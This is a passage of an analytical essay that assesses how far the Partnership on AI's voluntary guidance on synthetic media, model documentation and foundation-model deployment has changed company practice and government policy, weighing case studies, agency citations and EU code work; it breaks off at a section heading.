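# The Partnership on AI: what its guidance has changed in companies and government policy

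## What is the Partnership on AI, and how would its influence show?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in which technology companies, civil society groups, academics and news organisations write voluntary guidance on building and using artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. It is separate from the Global Partnership on AI, which governments set up. After ten years, PAI says it has changed what companies do and informed what governments write. This is hard to check because most of the evidence comes from PAI or its members.

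### Founders, members and money

The idea grew out of about a year of conversations among research scientists at the five companies. Writing as one of the founders on DeepMind's website, Mustafa Suleyman (2016) described in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices on the field's hardest ethical questions. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, the companies said in a joint statement that they would not use the new body to lobby governments, at least for now. PAI dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023.

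PAI now gives two versions of its origin. According to its anniversary timeline, five technology companies founded it. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, the founders were a coalition of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions. Suleyman's announcement supports the first version, since he names only companies. The second probably reflects PAI's subsequent recruitment of six directors from nonprofits to serve alongside six from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The discrepancy matters little in itself, but it shows how PAI's later descriptions of itself can differ from documents of the time.

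PAI had 100 member organisations, which it calls Partners, by September 2019, according to its *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019). In July 2026 it had more than 150, and it announced fourteen more that September and October. The Partners in its 2025 annual report include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the BBC, UNICEF and South Korea's AI safety institute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is not among them, but someone from Anthropic sat on the committee that guided PAI's work on the most capable models, according to PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*. The list of Partners therefore does not reliably show who shaped which document. Any organisation may apply to join, subject to the board's approval. Partners do not have to follow PAI's guidance, and they can leave,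 as the digital-rights group Access Now did in 2020.

In 2025 the Partnership on AI got 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a digest of PAI's tax filings, puts its total revenue for 2024 at about $9.0 million. If 2025 revenue was similar, companies gave about $4.8 million, a trivial amount for Microsoft.

PAI has rules meant to keep that money from influencing its work. It treats its main corporate funding as general support, which a donor cannot tie to a project. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit and nonprofit organisations. The directors approve overall strategy but do not decide what any project concludes. In 2025 PAI added a standing council of outside researchers to protect its independence, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

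These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular sentence in a particular document, but they do less to reduce PAI's dependence on its corporate funders. Each for-profit Partner gives year by year and can stop, and PAI would then have to find the money elsewhere. PAI can still publish guidance that its funders find inconvenient, but publishing a finding that a named funder ignored the guidance would be harder. Foundations add to the pressure because they like to fund work that has an impact, which gives PAI a strong reason to show them some. None of this is evidence that PAI has distorted a finding. But both kinds of funding give PAI a reason to want Google or Microsoft to be following its guidance, so when PAI reports that they are, a careful reader will look for a document that PAI did not write.

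### How PAI writes its guidance

*How We Work* describes PAI's usual methods. Steering committees of invited Partners and other experts meet regularly to advise on the work, workshops explore questions raised by PAI's programmes, and pilots test its recommendations in organisations. One example is the Synthetic Media Framework, PAI's guidance on AI-generated images, audio and video, which was drafted from January 2022 to January 2023. The steering committee and a separate working group each met every two weeks, PAI's staff took public comments, and more than 50 organisations contributed to the text. PAI made the final decisions on wording. It deliberately limited policymakers' role in the drafting, though a PAI representative told the Content Authenticity Initiative, in *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, that policymakers were an intended audience.

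One of PAI's criteria for choosing a topic is whether there is "potential for recommendations to be adopted by Partners". This is a sensible test for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it tilts the guidance towards things that companies are already willing to do. Some of the uptake that PAI later reports is therefore due to its choice of topics.

ABOUT ML, which PAI began in 2019, is one of the three products that matter most here. It covers what the makers of a machine-learning system should write down about it so that others can understand and question it. PAI published a reference document in 2021 and ran pilots in 2022 with the United Nations' humanitarian office, the software company Intuit and a firm called Biologit.

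The Synthetic Media Framework followed in February 2023. It recommends practices on consent, disclosure and transparency for builders of the technology, creators who use it and distributors who publish the results. Disclosure can be direct, such as a label or watermark that a viewer sees, or indirect, such as a signed record of origin inside the file.

The Model Deployment Guidance is for organisations that release foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that serve as a base for many applications. In the online version, PAI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer picks one of three levels of capability and one of four kinds of release, and gets a list of minimum practices and more ambitious ones. PAI released the first version for public comment in October 2023. According to the 2024 edition, PAI then widened the guidance to cover those who adapt,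 host or build applications on other people's models.

### What PAI cannot do

All three are voluntary, and PAI has no legal power over its Partners. On the Synthetic Media Framework, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) states, "PAI will not be auditing or certifying organizations." An organisation that formally supports the Framework agrees to join a community of practice, which involves regular discussions with the other supporters, and to contribute a yearly case example or analysis of how the Framework applies to a technology or product.

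On the website for its Framework, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, PAI describes the Framework as "like a constitution, not a set of laws", meaning that it offers values to interpret and few rules that anyone could break. PAI asks builders to "make best efforts" to embed indirect disclosure and asks platforms to use "reasonable" methods to find harmful media. If a company embeds a mark in its images that vanishes when somebody takes a screenshot, the company could still say that it had made its best efforts. PAI concedes in the same document that durable disclosure is an open research problem, so even an auditor with full access would struggle to show that the company hadn't followed the guidance.

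PAI can influence its supporters through publicity and through their peers. When a supporter describes its practices in public, outsiders can check that description.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose an invented company, Pixmill, sells an AI image generator and starts to label its output. Four kinds of evidence could help show whether PAI contributed to that decision, and they differ greatly in strength.

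The weakest evidence of influence is a citation. Pixmill publishes a policy on synthetic images with the Framework in a footnote. This shows that somebody at Pixmill knew of the Framework and thought it respectable enough to mention, but that person may have added the footnote after the policy was finished. Similarly, a government report that cites PAI shows that an official found the work worth listing, but not whether the work changed the policy.

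Reported adoption is stronger evidence of influence. Pixmill signs up as a supporter and states in a case study that it labels every image in line with the Framework. The company has now made a factual claim that could embarrass it if false. Still, Pixmill chose which product to write about and which failures to leave out, and PAI does not audit the account.

Observed practice is what outsiders find when they check what a company does. Suppose a researcher with no tie to Pixmill or PAI generates 500 images, checks each one for a visible label and an embedded record, then posts them all on social media and checks again. She finds the record in 480 images before posting and in 90 afterwards. She learns far more from this than she could from the case study: Pixmill does roughly what it claims, but most people who see its images online will see no sign of the embedded record. She still doesn't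 know why Pixmill labels its images, and even if every label were perfect, PAI might deserve none of the credit.

Crediting PAI with a change requires evidence that the change would not have happened, or not as soon, without PAI. This is the hardest evidence to get, because there are nearly always other possible explanations.

The most obvious other explanation for Pixmill's labels is a law. PAI noted in *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* that policymakers in China and Spain had announced efforts to require labels on AI-generated content. If Pixmill sells in either country, its lawyers may have asked for labels without reading the Framework. Or a larger competitor may have started labelling first, leading Pixmill's customers to ask why its images had no labels. Or Pixmill's engineers may have taken their watermark from a research paper published years before PAI's first draft.

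That last possibility is a real difficulty with PAI's work, because PAI openly builds on what already exists. It describes the Framework as "grounded in existing norms and practices". In the Model Deployment Guidance, it recommends that developers align their disclosures with established formats such as Model Cards and Datasheets, which are standard ways of describing a model or a dataset. Researchers proposed both before PAI wrote the guidance. A developer that publishes a model card is doing what PAI recommends whether or not anybody there has read the recommendation, so counting such developers would mostly measure how common model cards are.

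The case for PAI's influence would be stronger if dated minutes showed Pixmill's staff changing their plans after a PAI workshop and before any law was in prospect, or if the label had a feature that first appeared in the Framework. Better evidence would be that similar companies selling in the same countries stayed out of PAI and began labelling a year later or not at all. Even this would not be conclusive, because companies that join a body like PAI are likely to be the ones already inclined to label, so Pixmill might have labelled early anyway.

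This standard is demanding, and it can be unfair to PAI because much of what a forum does happens in conversation. Two engineers from rival companies might meet at a workshop, find that they have the same problem, and go home to work on it, leaving no written record of PAI's role. So a claim of influence that lacks proof should be treated as unproved rather than refuted.

### The anniversary timeline

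The fullest list of PAI's claimed successes is *Progress Through Partnership*, a year-by-year timeline that PAI wrote to celebrate its tenth anniversary in 2026. Most of its claims of outside influence rest on citations or reported adoption. The citations include one to ABOUT ML in the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights, and PAI counts several more by US agencies in 2024. The reports of adoption include Google DeepMind's use of PAI's recommendations on hiring the people who label training data, and the case studies from supporters of the Synthetic Media Framework. In one entry, PAI makes a stronger, causal claim that conversations between its members inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the group behind a widely used technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from. PAI offers no independent check of a company's conduct for any entry.

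PAI reasons in the same way in its *Annual Report 24* (2025). Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, writes there that PAI "fostered changes in industry practice" and informed public policy. For the first claim she cites the case studies, which are the companies' own accounts, and for the second she cites public bodies that have noted PAI's guidance. The claims may well be right, but they are somewhat stronger than the evidence she gives.

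Still, the timeline is useful as an index. Many entries name a company or an agency and a year, so a sceptic can find the document. Finlay seems to accept that the field needs more than this. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," she said when the Partnership on AI (2026) announced two new projects that July. "What it lacks is proof". One project is a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will describe their own actions and results. This is again reported adoption, on a larger scale. The other is an annual report that PAI calls an independent assessment of whether those actions achieve anything. Partners are helping to fund the work, and the hub will not open to the public until spring 2027.

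## Have companies adopted PAI's guidance on synthetic media, documentation and research practice?

Several companies have adopted parts of PAI's guidance. The best records are on synthetic media, because organisations that support the Synthetic Media Framework agree to describe publicly how they applied it. Some of the dates in their accounts are awkward for PAI.

### What the Framework asks for

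The Framework, which the Partnership on AI published on 27 February 2023, lists twenty practices. Builders should publish rules on acceptable use, give users a way to disclose that content is synthetic, and try to embed a signal of origin in their tools' output. Creators should say when a piece contains synthetic elements, especially when knowing this would change how the audience sees it. They should also explain how they got consent from the people depicted, except in reasonable artistic or satirical work.

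PAI asks more of a broadcaster, which chooses what it shows, than of a social network, which mostly carries other people's posts. A broadcaster should make sure the people depicted have consented, and should label synthetic material so clearly that no reasonable viewer could take it for real. A social network should act promptly on harmful fakes and label synthetic posts that it "confidently" detects. A network with poor detectors will seldom detect anything confidently, so it can label very little and still follow the guidance.

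Ten organisations backed the Framework at its launch. Meedan, which makes software for fact-checkers, lists them as Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and the start-ups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. By June 2025, 18 supporters had provided case studies, which Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) used in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* and called a "limited sample".

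PAI published eleven cases in March 2024 and five more that November, with contributions to the second set from Meta, Microsoft, Truepic, Thorn and researchers at Stanford (Partnership on AI, 2024). On its anniversary timeline, PAI counts 16 organisations that "reported on their adoption" of the Framework. If this refers to the same 16 cases, the count is generous, because one is PAI's own analysis of election deepfakes and in another WITNESS discusses artistic projects by other people.

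When the first case studies came out, PAI conceded in *From Principles to Practices* (2024) that technology companies often do use voluntary rules to stave off regulation, as critics allege. It insisted on the case studies to add some accountability. Its template let each organisation choose its subject, and the level of detail varied even though PAI "pushed emphatically for more". PAI hoped civil society groups would use the cases to hold companies to account, and said it would look for ways to help them press for specifics.

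### The BBC's documentary

In *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (Partnership on AI, 2024), the BBC describes a film on Alcoholics Anonymous whose interviewees had to stay anonymous. The producers gave the interviewees computer-generated faces because blurring can make people look like suspects. The interviewees agreed to this before filming. The narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption reading "Faces have been digitally altered" appeared whenever an interviewee was on screen. These steps match the Framework's guidance for creators, and the BBC calls the film "a meaningful implementation of the Framework".

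But the film aired on 7 December 2022, nearly twelve weeks before PAI published the Framework. PAI was working on drafts that year and was in contact with the BBC's research department, so an early version could have reached the producers. The BBC doesn't say that one did, and describes the captions as in line with its own editorial guidelines. On the day the film aired, the trade magazine Broadcast published an interview in which Daisy Scalchi, who had commissioned it, explained the need to signpost every altered face, but the article doesn't mention PAI.

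The BBC says it benefited from the Framework later. Its staff had a reference point for discussing synthetic media, and the exercise pushed them towards writing clear guidance for programme teams. The BBC had not tested whether viewers understood the captions. It found a gap in the Framework, which treats creators and distributors separately and offers little to an organisation that is both.

CBC considered the same technique for hiding a source's identity but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences were not yet familiar enough with synthetic media. The Framework was compatible with both decisions.

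### OpenAI and its image generator

OpenAI's case is more revealing because its staff argue with the guidance. In Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), they describe weighing three ways to show that a picture came from DALL·E, the company's image generator. Anyone with the right software can read metadata stored in the file, but taking a screenshot removes it. Hidden watermarks were also fairly easy for a determined person to evade. A classifier, a separate program that judges whether DALL·E made a picture, holds up better. In OpenAI's early internal tests, it was right more than 99% of the time on unaltered pictures and more than 95% after common changes such as cropping.

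OpenAI chose the classifier and announced it in October 2023, eight months after the Framework's launch. Although the case study's title suggests otherwise, a classifier doesn't build anything into an image. OpenAI also decides who may use it, so it doesn't help a stranger who sees the image on social media. Under the Framework, builders should make best efforts to embed a signal. OpenAI was not yet embedding one, and had explained why at some length.

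Early in 2024 OpenAI changed course and announced that it would add C2PA credentials, a signed record of origin, to all images from DALL·E 3, according to ABC News' *TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content*. So OpenAI did move towards the Framework's position after joining. The case study explains why OpenAI had held back, but not why it changed. PAI's reference for the change is an OpenAI post about that year's elections. OpenAI had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would develop provenance signals or watermarks, and one of its stated goals was to match its competitors' commitments. The elections, the promise or the competitors' commitments might each have been enough to prompt the change without PAI.

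OpenAI credits PAI with a smaller benefit. Writing the case study made its staff review months of decisions, which they found helpful. They also complained that the Framework gave no guidance on how to choose between durability and public access when the two conflict, or on who should be allowed to use a detector. PAI accepted some of this criticism. After reading the cases, it proposed to recommend using more than one disclosure method at a time and to define more clearly when something is synthetic enough to need a label.

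### TikTok's labels

The timing of TikTok's changes fits PAI's account best. TikTok had banned deepfakes of people in 2020, according to Tubefilter (2023), but had no general rule on labelling AI content when it helped launch the Framework. Three weeks later, de Bailliencourt (2023) announced new rules on synthetic media in *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines*. Social Media Today reported that users had to disclose realistic AI-made scenes with a sticker or caption. By August, TikTok had added a disclosure switch to the upload screen, with a warning that it might remove unlabelled videos.

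TikTok has since written in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* that it applied PAI's Framework to its own policies. PAI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* adds that the Framework gave TikTok a set of references on harmful uses, and that TikTok responded to the Framework's advice on disclosure. At the time, though, de Bailliencourt credited more than 100 organisations that TikTok had consulted and did not name PAI among them.

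Three weeks is also very little time to write rules for a billion users. TikTok presumably saw drafts of the Framework before agreeing to launch it, so PAI may have influenced the rules while both texts were in progress. Or TikTok may have supported the Framework because it matched what TikTok already planned. The public record is consistent with both explanations, and I can't tell which is right without TikTok's internal drafts.

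TikTok (2024) told the US senator Mark Warner in a letter that more than 37 million creators had used the labelling tool since the previous autumn. It had also begun to read C2PA credentials on uploads to label some videos automatically. According to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), its methods had helped label more than 1.3 billion videos by November 2025. This figure shows heavy use of the labels but not how well they work, because TikTok gave no estimate of how many AI videos it had missed. In the same post, TikTok acknowledged that labels can disappear when somebody edits a video or uploads it again elsewhere, and announced that it was becoming a sponsor of PAI.

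### Did C2PA come out of a PAI meeting?

Automatic labelling of this kind requires toolmakers and platforms to use the same standard. PAI's boldest claim about synthetic media is that its members "envisioned" that standard, C2PA, at a PAI meeting in 2019.

*Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, explains how media provenance works. A publisher's software records statements about a picture, such as when it was taken, and can link to earlier versions. It then computes a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and digitally signs the whole record. A reader's software checks the signature and the hash and shows who is vouching for the picture. The check reveals tampering, but it can't establish that the publisher's statements are true.

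Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic set up the coalition behind the standard in February 2021. According to its founding announcement (C2PA, 2021), the coalition combined the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe led, with Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led. No one quoted in the announcement mentions PAI, and PAI is also absent from the short history on C2PA's website.

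For Project Origin, however, the participants themselves support PAI's claim. Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues wrote *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* on behalf of the BBC, Microsoft, the New York Times and CBC/Radio-Canada. They say Origin began as three separate projects whose teams learned of one another through discussions, many of which grew out of PAI events, "notably a convening in London in May 2019". When C2PA launched, Microsoft similarly said that it knew the people at CBC and the New York Times through a PAI working group, and was pleased to find that they were already thinking about provenance.

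Microsoft co-founded PAI and might be inclined to flatter it, but the two news broadcasters and the newspaper endorsed the same history years before PAI's anniversary.

"Envisioned" is still too strong, because Microsoft's researchers had sketched their system soon after the World Economic Forum in early 2019, and the other teams already had their own projects when they met. On the Adobe side, C2PA's history describes Adobe starting the Content Authenticity Initiative in late 2019 with the New York Times and Twitter, and describes no role for PAI. PAI seems to have introduced people who were working separately on the same problem, and probably brought Project Origin about sooner, though they might have found each other anyway. This is still better evidence of PAI's influence than any of the three case studies offers, because several participants, independently of PAI's publicity, named a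 specific meeting and what came of it.

### What outsiders found on the platforms

Meta announced in February 2024 that it would label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In the company's post, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, described the invisible markers in images from Meta's own generator as in line with PAI's best practices. He did not say that Meta had adopted the markers because of PAI's guidance.

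Platforms have done poorly in independent tests of how they handle such markers. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying C2PA credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. In a larger test the same year, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

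The Post used a single video, so its test shows that the system can fail but not how often. Indicator's sample gives a much better estimate of the failure rate, though that rate depends on which image and video generators the testers chose. Four of the five platforms Indicator tested belong to companies that support the Framework. Those companies could argue that PAI asks them to label only what they confidently detect, but that defence is weak for the Post's video, because a signed record from the toolmaker is about the most reliable evidence a platform can detect.

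### Documentation

PAI's influence on documentation is harder to isolate, because ABOUT ML, like the Model Deployment Guidance, built on formats that others had proposed. Besides datasheets, PAI drew on model cards, which set out what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people, and on FactSheets, which IBM researchers had modelled on manufacturers' declarations about their products.

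The 2022 pilots could in principle have shown whether practices changed at the UN's humanitarian office, Intuit and Biologit. In its timeline, PAI writes only that the pilots "examine the AI transparency practices" of the three organisations. It does not name there any document that one of them began to publish, or any procedure that one of them kept up after the pilot.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) compared published model cards with the original proposal and found that teams often used the name but left out much of the proposed content. The researchers built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the missing parts, especially those on ethics. Their results describe practice in 2023 and don't directly concern PAI, but they are a good reason not to treat a model card as evidence that a developer follows ABOUT ML.

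### Data workers and a training logbook

PAI's 2021 recommendations on data enrichment led to a clearer case of reported adoption. Data enrichment is the work of people who label examples or rate a model's answers, often for low pay. DeepMind said in a 2022 post, *Best practices for data enrichment*, that it had worked with PAI to develop its procedures for hiring and treating these workers. The recommended steps included paying above the local living wage, running a pilot before the main project, and giving workers clear instructions and a way to communicate with the researchers.

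DeepMind named PAI as a collaborator and described what the two had developed, which is much stronger evidence than a footnote, but it is still DeepMind's account of itself. Finding out whether workers earned more or had an easier time would require pay records or interviews with them.

Meta's release of the large language model OPT-175B in May 2022 is a smaller success for PAI. Meta's researchers cited PAI's publication guidelines, along with guidance from the US standards agency NIST, when they explained why they were releasing their notes on the model's development, including a day-by-day logbook of its training. They also presented the release as part of Meta's commitment to open science. PAI is therefore right that Meta cited its norms, and the disclosure was unusually open, but it is unclear how much of that openness was due to PAI. PAI's timeline lists no later model for which Meta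 did the same.

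## How have governments used PAI's work?

PAI's timeline and annual reports list ten documents since 2020 in which American public bodies cited its work. None of the ten had the force of law. In the two cases where officials' use of the work is clearest, they treated it as further reading and as evidence that a problem exists, but did not take a rule from it. PAI also helped draft a European code that matters far more to companies than these documents do, though it has not shown which parts came from its suggestions.

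### The commission that cited ABOUT ML

The earliest citation on the Partnership on AI's timeline dates from 2020, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary commission that Congress set up in 2018, cited ABOUT ML. PAI writes that the citation appeared in recommendations to Congress, "highlighting it as a model" for documentation, but attributes it to "the National Security Council", which advises the president. The mistake is understandable, because NSCAI itself wrote "Council" for "Commission" in the preface to its *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

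In this abridged version of its advice on ethics, the commission recommended that agencies document every AI system they build or buy, including where the data came from, what the model is for, how it was tested and when it needs testing again. In an endnote on the data, the commission gave Datasheets for Datasets, which is older than PAI's ABOUT ML project, as an industry example. It recommended ABOUT ML, "an evolving body of work", only as further reading.

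The commission had other sources for the idea that agencies should document such things. In the preceding endnote, it traced its recommendations to earlier documentation requirements and cited a 2008 Defense Department standard, which predates PAI by eight years.

The same document cites PAI a second time, which PAI's timeline leaves out. The commission warned the military that machine learning could make personnel decisions unfair, and mentioned earlier problems in criminal justice, hiring and face recognition. For criminal justice, it cited PAI's report on the tools courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The report was used as evidence for a specific warning, which is arguably a better use of PAI's work than the one PAI advertises.

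The commission had ties to PAI. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, chaired its work on ethics (Horvitz and Young, 2021, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*) and is PAI's chair emeritus (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024, *Now, Later, and Lasting*). At least seven of the commission's 70-odd endnotes cite papers that Horvitz wrote or co-wrote. This isn't improper, since experts cite what they know, but it means the endnote on ABOUT ML is not an outsider's judgment. The endnote could also understate PAI's influence, because Horvitz may have brought ideas from PAI's discussions into the main text without anyone thinking to cite them.

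The commission could only make recommendations. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) covered six topics, with ethics last, after military research, export controls and others. The commission wanted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and several other departments to adopt its advice, and it included an updated version in its final report of March 2021. PAI's timeline lists no agency that later used ABOUT ML.

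### The Blueprint and the citations of 2024

According to PAI, the White House cited ABOUT ML in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. The Blueprint created no legal rights. It is now on the Biden White House's archived website.

Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* lists seven more citations of its work. Three are in NIST publications on synthetic content, the misuse of powerful models, and the risks of generative AI, the first two of which were still drafts. The other four are in a report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on policy in those areas, a research agenda from the State Department, a playbook from the foreign-aid agency USAID, and a page in the Labor Department's newsroom.

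PAI links to all seven but doesn't say which of its works each agency cited, or for what. It describes the citations as "demonstrating the impact" of its work, but a list of links isn't enough to show that.

None of the seven imposed a legal duty. Most carried out tasks from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Revoking the order did not automatically withdraw the guidance that agencies had written under it. USAID's playbook has the weakest standing, because the Trump administration dismantled the agency later that year.

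Finlay writes in the same report that public bodies have noted PAI's guidance, and she names NIST and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD lists the Model Deployment Guidance in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but it states below the entry that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". The OECD also invites users to describe how they applied each tool, and the entry for PAI's guidance has no such accounts. The listing is therefore not evidence that any official has used the guidance, though it may help officials find it.

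### NIST's report on monitoring

The Partnership on AI also says that a NIST report cited its 2025 progress report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Tanjaya and Pratt, on what people know about the effects of these models after release. PAI doesn't name the NIST report, but it is almost certainly *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026).

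NIST's staff reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 200 participants to find out why AI systems are hard to monitor once people are using them. They sorted statements from the papers and workshops into gaps, barriers to good monitoring, and open questions.

Rao and colleagues cite Tanjaya and Pratt for two barriers to companies sharing information. The first is legal, because a company's activity logs may contain personal data that it can't share without consent, and it may have promised business customers to keep their information private. The second is that companies competing for users and market share have little reason to share what they learn.

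Rao and colleagues make more use of an older PAI report, from 2024, on models that anyone can download and adapt. They draw on it at least six times, including for the points that it is often unclear what to measure, that developers and hosts each hold only part of the relevant information, and that large-scale monitoring is expensive. They also list PAI's AI Incident Database alongside similar collections from the OECD and MIT.

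This is the best American evidence that officials have used PAI's work, because they drew on it repeatedly for points that a reader can check. PAI is the only published source they give for the legal barrier to sharing logs. On most other points, it is one of several sources. For example, workshop participants and other researchers also complained about cost, so that passage would be much the same without PAI.

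NIST drew on PAI's diagnosis of the problems. Rao and colleagues describe their report's main contribution as identifying and documenting challenges, and they set no standard for companies to meet. A PAI recommendation therefore could not have become policy through this report, though it might through a later one that tries to solve the problems.

PAI again had a connection to the work through Jacob Pratt, co-author of the progress report, who was one of three outside reviewers NIST thanked for comments on drafts. As with Horvitz, this makes the citations less independent, but it also suggests that PAI has more influence through its people than through its publications. A reviewer can, for example, persuade an agency to drop a bad paragraph, which would not show up in the citations.

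NIST published the report in March 2026, fourteen months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so officials did not stop using PAI's work when the administration changed. For a workshop in May 2025, NIST's staff also still took their list of roles in the AI supply chain from the agency's 2024 guidance on misuse, one of the seven documents on PAI's list.

### Guidance before there is a law

Looking only for rules that governments have borrowed from PAI arguably misses most of what its guidance does for officials. Officials writing about a new technology need terms, categories and examples long before parliament passes a law. In 2020, NSCAI found no broadly accepted standards for building AI systems in line with the government's principles, only "candidate approaches" and some proven engineering practices. It cited PAI's ABOUT ML in a footnote, which gave officials a starting point. In 2025, NIST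 staff found little agreed terminology for monitoring, and PAI's reports helped them describe what was missing.

PAI reports that in 2024 it gave 23 briefings to policymakers and that 39 governments and multilateral organisations took part in its forums. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, praises one of those forums in the annual report that lists NTIA's citation. His praise is good evidence that PAI had access to the people writing policy, but not that this access led them to change anything.

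The objection is reasonable and probably describes how many of these citations came about. But if PAI's guidance has given officials a shared vocabulary, it should be easiest to see in documentation, where PAI has worked since 2019. Officials and companies still had no shared vocabulary for documentation by 2025. That September, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for a standard on documenting datasets and models described the existing guidelines and templates as "not clearly aligned". PAI had acknowledged the same problem that summer in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, writing that there was no consensus on the form or content of such documents.

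NIST decided to leave documentation of whole AI systems out of its draft because fewer people had studied it or put it into practice. The outline did not mention PAI, but it cited hardly any literature, so the omission proves little. NIST plans to pass its draft to the American committee that works on international AI standards. If wording from ABOUT ML survived that process, it would be much stronger evidence of PAI's influence than footnotes citing its work.

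### The European code

PAI's work on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could matter more than all ten American citations together. Companies that make foundation models can follow the voluntary code to show that they meet the transparency, copyright and safety requirements of a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

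PAI joined the plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts. The comments covered transparency and safety, and drew on work PAI had already published. PAI says that the final code reflects "most of our recommendations", but doesn't match any of them to a clause. The European Commission counts nearly 1,000 stakeholders in the process, and many of them must have asked for similar things.

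Some of PAI's advice is public, which allows a rough check. After the first draft came out in November 2024, PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offered the drafters three lessons from the Model Deployment Guidance.

PAI advised the code's drafters to tailor the rules to a model's capabilities and the way its developer releases it. Under the final code, companies do have more to do if their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but EU legislators had already made that distinction in the Act before PAI gave its advice. PAI also wanted guidance for the people who adapt models, host them or build applications on them, but the code is mainly for the companies that provide the models. PAI also advised the drafters to expect to revise the code, and when it was finished, PAI was still urging the Commission to commit to regular updates.

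None of this public advice led to a change that can be credited to PAI. Its written comments on later drafts were probably more specific, and some may well have altered the text. The most likely place is the list of systemic risks. PAI welcomes the drafters' decision to cover a wider range of these risks in response to feedback, including risks to fundamental rights, but doesn't say whose feedback persuaded them.

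PAI could easily settle much of this by publishing its dated comments alongside the successive drafts. If a phrase appeared in the code only after PAI had proposed it, and no other participant had asked for it, that would be good evidence of influence. PAI is already open about what it did not get, which was more guidance on what companies should tell the public about their models and robust legal protection for outside evaluators. It has asked for both in future versions.

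The EU has a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which is much closer to the subject of the Synthetic Media Framework. PAI lists no contribution to that code on its timeline. It may have contributed without listing it, but the omission is surprising because synthetic media is the subject on which PAI has the most experience.

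## Has PAI changed the conduct of frontier developers?

There is little sign that PAI has changed how frontier developers behave. It has twice checked whether the makers of foundation models follow part of its Model Deployment Guidance. The first time, it found significant progress only where companies had business reasons to act. PAI has an incentive to report success, so these unflattering results are more believable than its anniversary claims.

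### How the guidance assigns practices

A developer using the Partnership on AI's online tool first places its model in one of three levels. The lowest is for models with a single narrow job, such as generating music. The middle level is for models that can produce convincing fake media or work across many tasks. PAI's examples include GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT. The top level, "Paradigm-shifting or Frontier", is for models well beyond the current state of the art.

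GPT-4 was among the most capable models on sale in 2023, so PAI seems to have written the top level mainly for future models. A model can qualify by meeting any one of several tests, one of which is that its provider lets it run commands or act directly in the real world. AI agents now do this routinely, so on a literal reading many current products belong at the top level.

The developer then picks a type of release. It can let anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), offer access only through its own service, keep the model inside the company, or release a limited version for research. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and cut people off, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. For a narrow model with open weights, PAI therefore asks for safety features that are hard to remove, and only suggests light monitoring of public forums.

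A developer that later adds major new abilities, such as video, should repeat the process. PAI advises developers to choose the higher level when in doubt, but each developer classifies its own model.

The minimum practices are also open to interpretation. For the same kind of model, PAI asks the developer to publish a "key ingredient list", which "can include" the computing power used, the architecture and the approach to training data. A company could leave out the training data and still argue that it had published a list.

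### The first check

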